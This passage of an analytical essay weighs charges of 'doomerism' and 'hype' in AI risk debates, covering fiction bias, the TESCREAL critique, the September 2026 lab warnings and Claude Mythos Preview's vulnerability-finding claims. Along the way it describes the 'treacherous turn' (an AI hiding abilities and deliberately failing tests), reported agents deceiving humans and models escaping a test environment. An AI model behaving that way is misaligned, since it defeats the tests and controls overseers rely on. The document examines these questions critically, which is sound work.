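Fiction can also make people less worried than they should be. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom describes a "good-story bias". He asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity goes extinct without warning. He thinks this may be much more likely than a war in which heroes defeat an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. If films shape what seems realistic, people will overestimate the chance of a robot war and may dismiss a sudden, undramatic end as far-fetched.

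Correcting this bias could therefore make someone more worried overall. Suppose a person puts the chance of a robot war at 4 per cent and of sudden extinction at 0.1 per cent. After thinking about why only the war seems realistic, they might change the figures to 1 and 5 per cent, which raises the total from about 4 to 6 per cent. Bostrom says only that the total might rise, and he doesn't measure the bias. Most of the students in Budapest thought the films exaggerated, so they had already partly corrected for it.

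Experience of small disasters can mislead people too. Yudkowsky (2008) argues that people treat them as an upper limit on how bad things can get. For example, after a dam stops minor floods, people build on the flood plain, and the rare major flood then destroys so much that average yearly damage rises. The incidents of 2026 could have a similar effect if people conclude from a few recoverable failures that all AI failures are recoverable.

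Resemblance to a film can also make a serious concern easy to dismiss. In *Facing ai extinction* (2023), a *New Scientist* comment, a researcher with ten years in the field recalls that AI researchers were too quick to call outsiders ignorant and to label their worries science fiction. In the writer's experience, the researchers often didn't know the arguments themselves. Kahane notes that debunking can apply to both sides of a dispute. Here it applies equally to people who reject a danger because it sounds like a film and people who believe in it for that reason.

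Optimism about AI has fictional sources too. Grba argues that science fiction inspires hopes of immortality and limitless intelligence as well as alarm, and that technology companies use its cultural legacy to overpromise. Some hopeful stories are meant to change people's expectations. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* reports that the Future of Life Institute, tired of seeing the Terminator in every article about its work, has sponsored contests for stories about friendly AI. In one entry, an AI system distributes goods fairly to everyone. Such stories may help people decide what they want, but they are no better as evidence for confidence than *The Terminator* is for fear.

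### When to lower confidence

A fictional source should make a person less confident that a danger is real in any of these cases:

- They have no reason for the fear that would remain if they deleted the story.
- Nothing they could learn about the technology would make them more or less afraid.
- They accept arguments for the danger that they would find too weak on any other subject.

People should discard only the part of a fear that comes from fiction. Someone may expect humanoid soldiers because of a film and expect AI to resist shutdown because of an argument. They should stop expecting the soldiers but judge the argument on its merits.

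The number of separate sources behind a widespread fear also matters. A million people who fear AI because they saw the same film provide no more evidence than the screenwriters had when they wrote it. A hundred engineers who became worried after each examined a different system would provide much more, even if they had all seen the film too.

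## Judging the charge of doomerism

Critics who call people doomers may be making any of several charges, and any one of them can be true of a person without the others. Sometimes they mean that worried people picked up the worry from one another. If a hundred worried engineers all did so, their number adds little to the evidence. Critics may also mean that the worried are gloomy by nature, anxious about their status, committed to a dangerous ideology, followers of a substitute religion, or believers in a theory that no evidence could refute.

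A charge of doomerism might refute someone's alarm by showing that the danger isn't real. It might only make that person's alarm a weaker reason for others to worry, or it might do neither.

### How the word entered the debate

The legal scholar John Danaher wrote about "doomsayers" with some sympathy in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), though he noted that others already mocked talk of superintelligence as the "Rapture of the nerds". On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced in a post that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity", saying humanity clearly wasn't going to make AI safe. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, calls the post "ostensibly" an April Fool's joke. The post made it easy to see the most alarmed writers as people who had given up.

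"Doomer" then became the name for one side of a public quarrel. Torres, in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, describes a widening divide between doomers and AI "boosters". Field lists "doomer" and "accelerationist" as examples of name-calling in an increasingly tribal debate. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that by September 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, was blaming alarm about AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex".

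The word "doomer" covers people with very different views. Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 per cent. Someone who puts it at 10 per cent expects humanity to survive, but may get the same label.

### Temperament and status

Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* describes a story by Arthur C. Clarke in which a telephone network becomes conscious and a researcher discusses what it might do "with a certain grim satisfaction". Some people seem to enjoy predicting disaster. Others are anxious. The 2015 survey of American fears found that people who feared AI also tended to fear drones and loneliness.

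Critics can point to one of Yudkowsky's past predictions. According to The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), he once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The reviewer adds that a person can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

A small calculation with invented figures shows how much temperament matters. Suppose the evidence puts the chance of some danger at 5 per cent, and then somebody warns about it.

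| The person warns about ... | Chance that the danger is real, after the warning |
|---|---|
| 60% of real dangers and 5% of false ones | 39% |
| 90% of real dangers and 60% of false ones | 7% |
| everything | 5% |

A warning from the first person should worry us a great deal, while one from the third should leave our estimate of the chance at 5 per cent. Someone's temperament can make their testimony worthless, but it gives us no reason to think the danger is less likely than the other evidence suggests.

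The charge of status anxiety has two versions. One is that professionals fear AI because it could make their expertise worthless. That may explain worry about jobs, where the anxiety could be entirely fitting, but it explains worry about extinction poorly. The other is that predicting the end of the world makes people feel important. A person's testimony is weaker if their reputation depends on alarm, just as reassurance is weaker if it comes from someone paid by an AI company. But without evidence that people's worry about extinction rises and falls with their own prospects, either version of the charge is a guess about motives.

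### The TESCREAL account

The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the most developed ideological charge. They coined the word TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements:

- transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings
- extropianism and cosmism, two closely related movements that favour settling space and creating "posthuman" minds
- singularitarianism, the expectation that people will soon create superhuman intelligence
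- rationalism, a community that Yudkowsky founded to improve how people reason
- effective altruism, which uses evidence to try to do as much good as possible
- longtermism, which gives great weight to effects on the distant future

Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces the paper in which Gebru and Torres set out the theory. They trace the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's, back to the eugenics movement, and argue that developers use the language of safety to avoid accountability. Jaiswal writes that they want researchers to build systems with a well-defined purpose instead.

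The theory does not explain alarm about AI well, because Gebru and Torres place both Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen in the bundle. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths. If both men hold the same ideology, something else must explain why only Yudkowsky dreads AI.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the two men share unusual assumptions, such as that AI will largely determine humanity's future, just as Republicans and Democrats would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everybody who holds one of the seven views as if they held them all. Torres rejects the whole bundle and still supports a moratorium on AI research, as Yudkowsky does.

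Grouping people by ideology can also lead to bad predictions. In January 2026, Bareis and colleagues wrote that Andreessen and others with ties to Vice President JD Vance had helped bring existential risk from AI to the centre of American policymaking. Eight months later, Trump called that risk a hoax.

Brennan thinks Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts. People who expect AI to cause extinction within 30 years worry about AI, and people who don't expect it worry more about the climate. This is mostly right, but Brennan goes too far in adding that philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". Toby Ord estimates that climate change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction. If that is right, Brennan thinks a longtermist should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes, while other people should just give the climate somewhat more priority. In Brennan's own example,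 then, people who agree on the probability accept very different sacrifices because their philosophies differ.

The TESCREAL account doesn't refute the alarm, because longtermism bears on how bad extinction would be, not how likely it is. A person who rejects longtermism can ignore arguments that depend on trillions of future lives, but the eight billion people alive now still count. The account does make the alarm weaker evidence of danger where worried people got their views from the same small circle. According to Globaia's summary of the paper, not everyone associated with these movements holds all the views, and the paper is about the ideologies behind the race to build AGI. Using it to dismiss a particular worried person therefore goes beyond what it claims.

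### A secular apocalypse

*The AI Apocalypse*, from the Social Science Research Council, compares the utopia that AI optimists expect with the Messianic Age in Judaism, when the wolf will live with the lamb. Doomers expect the same turning point, the arrival of superhuman AI, but think it will end badly.

Barnett and colleagues, who run an AI company, call the method of Yudkowsky and Soares's book "more theology than science". They say the book describes ultrapowerful beings that don't exist, relies on parables and long chains of abstract reasoning, and offers a stark choice between salvation and extinction. They also warn against dismissing the book just by calling its authors religious leaders.

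That warning is sensible, because a true prediction can sound religious. A nuclear war would resemble the end of the world in many scriptures, but the danger is still real. The resemblance can still remind people that predictions of doom have a poor record. The Guardian's reviewer mentions Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to bring disaster, and the Y2K computer bug. Yudkowsky and Soares give examples of people playing down a real danger, such as leaded petrol and Chernobyl. The record is also less informative about extinction than about smaller disasters, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction.

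A commenter on *The AI Messiah*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a good account of when to rely on such a record. People who have heard many convincing arguments turn out to be wrong learn not to be persuaded by the next one, which the commenter calls "epistemic learned helplessness". This is often wise for someone who can't judge the argument, but someone who can would be ignoring evidence if they looked only at how similar arguments had fared.

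A better sign of a faith is how its followers respond when a prediction fails. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet. If evaluators find in September 2027 that agents are nowhere near this, he should become less worried, or at least explain what he got wrong. If he only moves the date, the religious comparison will look much fairer.

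### Theories that no evidence could refute

In a 2015 paper, Danaher compares one argument for AI risk with an argument about God. Many atheists say that a good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only if it were necessary for some greater good. Some suffering, like that of a deer dying unseen in a forest fire, seems to serve no such purpose. They conclude that it probably serves none, and therefore that God probably doesn't exist. Sceptical theists reply that humans know too little to draw this conclusion, since God may have reasons beyond our understanding.

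According to Danaher, Bostrom makes a similar argument. Critics had suggested keeping an advanced AI system in a sealed environment and releasing it only after it had behaved well in many tests. Bostrom answered that a hostile system might realise it was being tested and behave well until people could no longer stop it. He called this the "treacherous turn". The system might even deliberately fail difficult tests to hide its abilities. In both cases, the believer says that people dealing with a far superior mind can't infer how things are from how they seem.

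Danaher thinks Bostrom's idea of the treacherous turn, in which an AI hides its intelligence and bides its time, could lead to either of two opposite conclusions. One is that the idea is absurd. If a system can hide its intelligence perfectly, then Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson might already have been doing so in 2015. The philosopher David Hume argued that past sunrises can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, but people still rightly make plans for the morning. On this view, developers should drop or revise the idea and carry on with careful testing. The other conclusion is that Bostrom isn't worried enough, and that people should shut down all AI research at once.

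Danaher doesn't choose between the two conclusions. He thinks the debate needs a standard for deciding which possibilities to take seriously, and he says that legitimate concerns about AI can "easily survive" his criticisms. So even if the first conclusion is right, it refutes only one reason for distrusting tests, and the other reasons for alarm remain.

A middle position is that the strength of a test's evidence depends on how good AI systems are at deception, and researchers can study that. Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of being hostile, and that safe systems always pass the test. If hostile systems always pass too, the chance stays at 10 per cent after a pass. If only one hostile system in ten can fake its way through, a pass cuts the chance to about 1 per cent.

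In 2015, nobody had evidence that Watson could deceive its testers. By September 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), a series of hacks had shown that AI agents can conspire to deceive humans. The treacherous turn is now more than a mere possibility, though hiding a hostile aim for years is much harder than misleading people during a task.

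Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI system's friendly behaviour reveals little about its motives. Barnett and colleagues call their position unfalsifiable and object that one could say the same of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but that is implausible without specific evidence. This is a good objection to anyone who discounts every friendly act. But Barnett and colleagues were writing in November 2025, before the incidents of 2026, and people would be more suspicious of the cookies if the coworker had recently broken into another company.

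A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay objected that theory can count as well as empirical evidence, since an engineer can predict from a design that a bridge will collapse. But engineers trust their theory because it has worked for other bridges. Barnett and colleagues similarly ask for a theory of AI motives that makes testable predictions about today's systems.

A theory that fits every possible observation might still be true, so this charge doesn't refute the alarm. But no observation can support such a theory. Someone who says that good behaviour by AI agents proves nothing, because hostile systems would behave well too, can't treat the bad behaviour of 2026 as confirmation unless their theory made that behaviour more likely.

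### What divides the two sides

Koçak and colleagues found that worried and sceptical podcast guests mostly didn't clash over values. We would expect them to if alarm came mainly from ideology. The study collected 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 16 were neutral and the rest optimistic or pessimistic. The researchers paired the optimistic conclusions with the pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. In 82 per cent of the 9,182 pairs, nobody could consistently hold both conclusions.

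The language models searched these pairs for "root" disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement. The table compares how common each type of root disagreement was with how often speakers used that type of premise. Definitions account for the small remainder.

| Subject | Share of root disagreements | Share of premises |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40% | 29% |
| What will happen | 26% | 11% |
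| What is true now | 19% | 39% |
| What is good or bad | 11% | 17% |

Forecasts caused more than twice as many disagreements as expected from their share of the premises, and current facts caused only half as many. Optimists and pessimists used a similar mix of premises. Pessimists mostly told stories about losing control, while optimists answered that progress will be gradual, or that people design AI and needn't give it dangerous drives.

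This counts against the view that doomers simply have strange values, but not decisively. Speakers left more than 40 per cent of their value judgements unstated, so the models had to infer them. Guests on a technology podcast may also prefer to talk about mechanisms.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, organised an adversarial collaboration on the question, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Small groups of experts worked together for months, which gave unstated values plenty of time to surface. According to Koçak and colleagues' summary of the results, the experts barely moved towards each other, and they again disagreed mostly about forecasts and causes. Each side could accuse the other of being closed to evidence, but we would also expect this result if the decisive evidence doesn't exist yet.

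Field's survey is the main evidence for a different explanation, that sceptics don't know the arguments. Only 21 per cent of the 111 experts knew the term "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well, and those who knew it better were less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks. Among experts familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

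Field describes the link between unfamiliarity and low concern as strong, but the correlation for instrumental convergence was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that answer. About one in ten of the people Field contacted responded, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the study. They knew the terms and were much more worried than the other respondents, so they could have produced part of the correlation by themselves.

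The survey also measured familiarity with one community's vocabulary. People who know a community's terms are probably more likely to share its beliefs, just as people who can define "transubstantiation" are probably more likely to be Catholic, but that isn't evidence that the beliefs are true. The most worried experts were slightly less familiar with the technical side of machine learning, so each camp could accuse the other of ignorance. Reading a short text hardly changed the experts' views, whichever text Field gave them. This is weak evidence against the idea that hearing the arguments would make sceptics worried.

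### From "hoax" to guardrails

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, citing the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing ability to build its own successors. Two days later Trump replied on social media that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX". RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I am the Hoax Buster". He put fear of AI on a list of hoaxes that, according to Basu, also included climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

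Trump gave some reasons, saying that limits on AI would help China and asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. The first is a reason to worry about regulation, and it could be correct even if AI is extremely dangerous. The second is a reason to wonder about the companies' motives, though a warning that would cost the speaker money is usually more believable. Neither is evidence about whether a swarm of agents could take over the internet.

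On 8 November, an interviewer for the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked Trump whether the United States should accept AI's risks to stay ahead of China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he now described AI's dangers as manageable rather than a hoax. He said he didn't object to guardrails and was willing to work on them with Democrats, provided the country didn't fall far behind China. In Global Times' *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026), Xiao Qian, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua University, pointed out that the interview came days after midterm elections in which Americans opposed data centres and wanted stricter regulation.

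The shift had limits. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November that AI's risks needed careful management but that he would oppose rules that held back the technology, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

By November Trump was calling the risk "manageable" rather than a hoax, which meant he accepted that there was some risk. But "manageable" isn't an assessment either until somebody says which risk they mean, how large it is and what would keep it under control. In eight weeks, a person who relied on Trump's descriptions would have gone from believing there was no danger to believing there was a manageable one, without learning anything about AI.

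### The charge of denial

People alarmed about AI have their own label for scepticism, "denialism". Field cites Yampolskiy's paper "AI Risk Denialism" and compares scepticism about AI safety with the scepticism about climate science that delayed action on the climate. Field adds that undue alarm could do harm too.

Like "doomer", "denial" combines the claims that sceptics are complacent by nature, profit from AI, don't know the arguments, and wouldn't change their minds whatever the evidence. None of these would show that AI is dangerous. Barnett and colleagues have an obvious interest in concluding that their work won't destroy the world. That is a reason to check their arguments instead of taking their word, but not to think the arguments fail.

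The comparison with climate change assumes too much. People who deny global warming reject measurements that scientists have repeated for decades. Nobody has comparable measurements of the risk of AI catastrophe, and 43 per cent of Field's experts thought people overstate such risks. LeCun gives reasons for expecting people to recover from AI failures. He may be wrong, but he is making a forecast, as Yampolskiy is, rather than denying an established result.

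Some sceptics may still be in denial. A person who felt safe in 2023 because AI couldn't plan might reasonably stay calm today for another reason, but they should admit that the old one no longer holds, now that AI agents carry out long projects by themselves. If they replace each reason as it fails and never become more worried, their confidence is as hard to refute as the most extreme doomer's.

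### Questions for the critic

These questions help to separate fair criticism of an alarmed group from name-calling:

- Which claim is the critic making, and about which people?
- Which premise in the group's argument does the critic reject, and why?
- Has the critic shown that a bias affected the group's conclusion, or only that the group had a reason to be biased?
- Would the critic make the same complaint about people who are equally confident that AI is safe?
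- Is the critic saying that the danger isn't real, or only that the group's word isn't enough to establish it?

Sacks and his podcast co-hosts do badly by these standards. Basu reports that they suggested the warnings of September 2026 were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and to competition from open-source AI. Even if some people did coordinate, that wouldn't show their warnings were wrong, and the companies that spoke up for AI that month had interests too.

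Barnett and colleagues do much better, despite their comparison with theology. They question the particular premise that people will get only one try at making a superintelligent system safe. They argue that AI systems will probably pass through a stage at which they are hard to control but unable to take over. They say Microsoft is in that position today, because nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't conquer the world. A worried person can reply that the stage will be too short to learn from, or that a system might hide its faults until the stage is over.

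## Judging the charge of hype

The charge of hype is about money, while calling someone a doomer is usually a complaint about how that person thinks. When the head of an AI company warns that AI could kill everyone, he also tells investors that he thinks his company is building something immensely powerful. Critics suspect that this is the warning's purpose, or at least its main effect.

### Criti-hype

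Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) quotes his definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Such critics accept a company's inflated claims about a product but call it terrifying instead of wonderful. Vice, which interviewed Vinsel for a podcast, joked that people say a technology could ruin us all "when they're selling something". But his definition also covers critics who have nothing to sell, such as a professor who promotes a machine that doesn't work by warning about its power.

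*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper about regulating AI that can't do what its sellers promise, gives the example of emotion AI, software that is supposed to detect what people feel. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act focused on the danger of mass emotional manipulation, until campaigners drew lawmakers' attention to the harm the software was already doing.

The early concern was criti-hype because it credited the software with powers it didn't have. If a machine is as powerful as its maker says, a warning about it is accurate, however well it sells. So nobody can show that a warning is criti-hype without finding out what the technology can do.

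Critics say that warnings of catastrophe could benefit AI companies in several ways. Serazio argues that the industry has spent so much money that only an extraordinarily powerful product could justify it. Saying that AI could wipe out civilisation, he suggests, implies that it can also handle ordinary office work. Richard Seymour, in the Jacobin essay, adds that the danger gives the companies a reason to exist, because they can say that worse people will build the technology if they don't. He notes that such fears helped to justify founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to Google's DeepMind. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, suspects that companies asking for regulation want rules that would raise their rivals' costs.

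### Whether alarm brings in money

In January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", a long essay about the dangers of AI. Seventeen days later, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* calls the essay "a pitch deck too" and says the timing was no coincidence.

The timing proves little by itself. A deal that large takes a while to arrange, so the talks had probably begun before the essay appeared. Investors could also see that Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast. To show that the essay helped, somebody would need to know what investors would have paid without it.

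The economics blog Noahpinion calls the warnings a terrible sales pitch and compares them to a door-to-door salesman mentioning that his company's microwaves have a 2 to 25 per cent chance of destroying the human race. Both views could be right about different audiences. An investor might pay more for a share in a technology that could transform the world, while a customer who hears that the product may kill them has a reason to avoid it. Serazio himself describes AI as deeply unpopular.

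For years, most leaders of the largest AI sellers played down the danger, which would be odd if talk of extinction reliably made money. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that fear of an AI overlord was overhyped. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Altman also became less alarmed over time, which is unexpected for someone using fear to sell. In early 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023, when ChatGPT was a worldwide success, he said he didn't think people would go extinct.

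A critic could answer that a young company gains more from drama than an established one, and Altman's change of tone would fit that. These statements therefore count against the idea that the whole industry uses talk of extinction as a sales tactic, but they can't rule it out for a start-up that needs money.

The AI industry also didn't invent the fear, though it may well have spread it. Bostrom was already writing about existential risks from AI in 2002, 13 years before OpenAI existed. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian MPs that these concerns go back decades, according to the record on openparliament.ca, though he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, nevertheless calls the fear a story "imposed by the AI industry itself".

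### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and left the industry, as Hajdari (2026) reported for Euronews. He had spent three years training models at Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade ends, and that this was not a marketing stunt. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, not fake. He also said they shouldn't be making such a decision alone.

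The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. His colleague Samuel Marks added that senior employees tend to be more concerned than junior ones. Senior people usually know more and own more shares, so either knowledge or a financial motive could explain the difference.

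The news site Zeteo published an essay from each side. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) wrote that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth will die. He said a weaker version of his view, "at least a 10% chance," had become mainstream among AI researchers. Marx replied the next day that people should be cautious about the industry's warnings and not assume the industry is the most trustworthy source on where the technology is heading.

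Marx's advice is sensible for statements by companies, but it doesn't apply to Soares, who runs a nonprofit and wants the companies to stop. He has an interest in alarm because he has written a book about it, but he has no obvious interest in making AI look like a good investment.

Several critics accept that the warnings were sincere. Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith, and Seymour doesn't doubt it. Serazio says their alarm is part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". This version of the charge is easier to defend because nobody has to be lying, but it proves less, since a sincere warning that attracts investors may still be true.

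Ball has a better objection, which is about evidence. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the OpenAI models that had broken out of their test environment, a story anyone could have read in the news. And nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his number. The Next Web similarly notes that the number is one person's estimate of an unprecedented event, not a measurement. Unless Hubinger explains it, outsiders can't tell whether it reflects something he has seen at work or only how worried he feels.

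Ball also dislikes the word "rogue". He cites Melanie Mitchell's point that OpenAI's engineers had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the models a route to the internet. The operators could have switched the models off at any time if they had been paying attention. Ball is right that talk of rogue AI hides the company's responsibility. But the carelessness is also a reason to take the warnings more seriously, because the safety of a more powerful system would depend on the same sort of people remembering to close such routes.

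Seymour attacks the theory behind the warnings. He says a language model is a fixed function with no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that alarmed researchers treat a convenient way of speaking as if it described a real cause. The computer scientist Cal Newport's description of AI agents in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* suggests an answer. An ordinary computer program prompts the model for the next step toward a goal, carries out the suggestion, records the result and repeats the process, sometimes for days. The program provides the persistence that Seymour says the model lacks, whether or not anything in the system has goals in a deeper sense.

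Newport doesn't believe such agents can become superintelligent, but he thinks they can do enormous harm when developers give them hacking tools and leave them unsupervised. He wants the companies to stop making them more powerful. He also rejects the financial explanation for the companies' behaviour. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could abandon these agents with almost no effect on their projected revenue, so he guesses they carry on because they believe superintelligence will either save the world or destroy it. He may underestimate the lost revenue, since customers also pay for agents that can work alone for hours. But if he is even partly right, greed doesn't explain why the companies are taking the risk.

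### How much an interested warning is worth

A financial motive weakens a warning in the same way as a gloomy temperament, and an invented example shows by how much. Suppose your other evidence puts the chance that some AI danger is real at 5 per cent, and a company that profits from sounding powerful warns you about it. You think the company would give this warning 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real, and 60 per cent of the time if it weren't. A disinterested expert is more reluctant to speak, and would warn you 60 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 10 per cent of the time if it weren't.

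If 50 of 1,000 such dangers are real, the company warns about 45 of the real ones and 570 of the others, so 45 of its 615 warnings are correct. The expert warns about 30 of the real ones and 95 of the others, so 30 of the expert's 125 warnings are correct.

| Source of the warning | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Chance the danger is real, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that gains from alarm | 90% | 60% | 7% |
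| Disinterested expert | 60% | 10% | 24% |
| Company that hides real dangers | 30% | 60% | 3% |

The expert's warning raises the chance by 19 percentage points and the company's by only about 2, so reacting to both in the same way is a serious mistake. But the company's warning is still weak evidence of danger rather than evidence of safety.

A warning is evidence of safety only if the source is less likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't, as in the last row. Tobacco companies played down the harm their products did, and an AI company might talk freely about imaginary disasters while keeping quiet about a real one. But a critic who relies on this also has to accept that, with the same figures, silence from such a company would raise the chance of danger from 5 to about 8 per cent.

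More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). In the example, ten independent warnings from sources like the company in the first row would raise the chance from 5 to 75 per cent. But the employees' signatures are far from independent, because they work for a handful of companies, read the same internal reports and own similar shares.

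Even honest staff at these companies could raise many false alarms, because people who already thought AI was dangerous and important may have been more likely to take jobs there.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Nobody can yet check whether the extinction warnings are right, but AI companies also warn about nearer dangers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would let a group of partner organisations use the model, but not the public, because it was too good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic said AI models could now outdo "all but the most skilled humans" at this, and that Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman called the decision a "terrifying warning sign". He thought that if such a tool became widely available, every criminal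 and terrorist group could hack major infrastructure.

Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, objected that the ability wasn't new. Researchers found in 2024 that GPT-4 could exploit 87 per cent of the known flaws they gave it, and Anthropic had said that its earlier model, Opus 4.6, discovered more than 500 unknown ones. On a cybersecurity benchmark, Mythos scored 83.1 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 per cent, which Newport considers solid progress and nothing like a nightmare. The improvement looks more impressive in the failure rate, which fell by about half, from 33.4 to 16.9 per cent.

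Newport also reported an experiment by the security researcher Stanislav Fort, who tested whether eight cheap models that were already available could find one of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. All of them did. But one of Newport's readers pointed out that Fort's company had shown the models the faulty code, often with hints. In its own report, the company called the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve without such help. Spotting a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it in a large codebase. Bruce Schneier nevertheless agreed with Newport that nobody needed Mythos to find these flaws.

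The objection about Firefox is stronger. Another critic, Philo Groves, noted that Mythos's attack on it required certain security features to be off. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos turned Firefox bugs into a working attack 72 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for Opus 4.6. But it nearly always used the same two bugs, which developers have since fixed. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos fully succeeded only 4.4 per cent of the time. Quoting the 72 per cent alone was therefore misleading about the danger to ordinary users.

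The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models independently. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. This supports Anthropic's claim that the model was a real advance, although such a network is a fairly easy target. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), the institute reported that by December two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Nobody was defending that network, and a setup error had given the models extra access. Even so, this was fast progress for eight months, and calling the gains merely incremental now looks complacent.

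Records of real software flaws also increased. The total for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any previous full year, and also credits language models, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

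The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 per cent, but the number of exploited flaws has probably doubled. At that rate, 100,000 recorded flaws would include 1,400 exploited ones, while the 2025 total would include fewer than 700. The number could still rise, because attackers may take months to exploit a flaw after someone records it.

Flaws have been fixed much more slowly than they have been found. Anthropic keeps a public list of the flaws that AI has found in its project with the partner organisations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck reviewed that list and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4 per cent of these flaws were known to be fixed.

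| Part of the warning | Score by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI can find serious flaws in very large numbers | Right |
| Mythos was a big advance on earlier models | Partly right: it beat the institute's test network first, but two bugs produced most of its success with Firefox |
| A general release would let any criminal attack major infrastructure (Friedman's version) | Unknown |

The last row may stay unknown. We would expect to see no disaster whether Anthropic prevented attacks by withholding the model or the danger had been exaggerated all along. We also can't tell how much the decision cost the company. Withholding a product that customers want is expensive, but some sceptics suspected that Mythos wasn't ready for sale, in which case Anthropic gained publicity while giving up little revenue.

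Newport concluded in April that people should "almost entirely discount" what AI companies say until someone independent has checked it. A software company that followed his advice too literally would have been poorly prepared for the many flaws that emerged later in the year, while one that believed Friedman would have expected a catastrophe. It would have been better to treat Anthropic's announcement as a reason to test the claim quickly.

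### GPT-2

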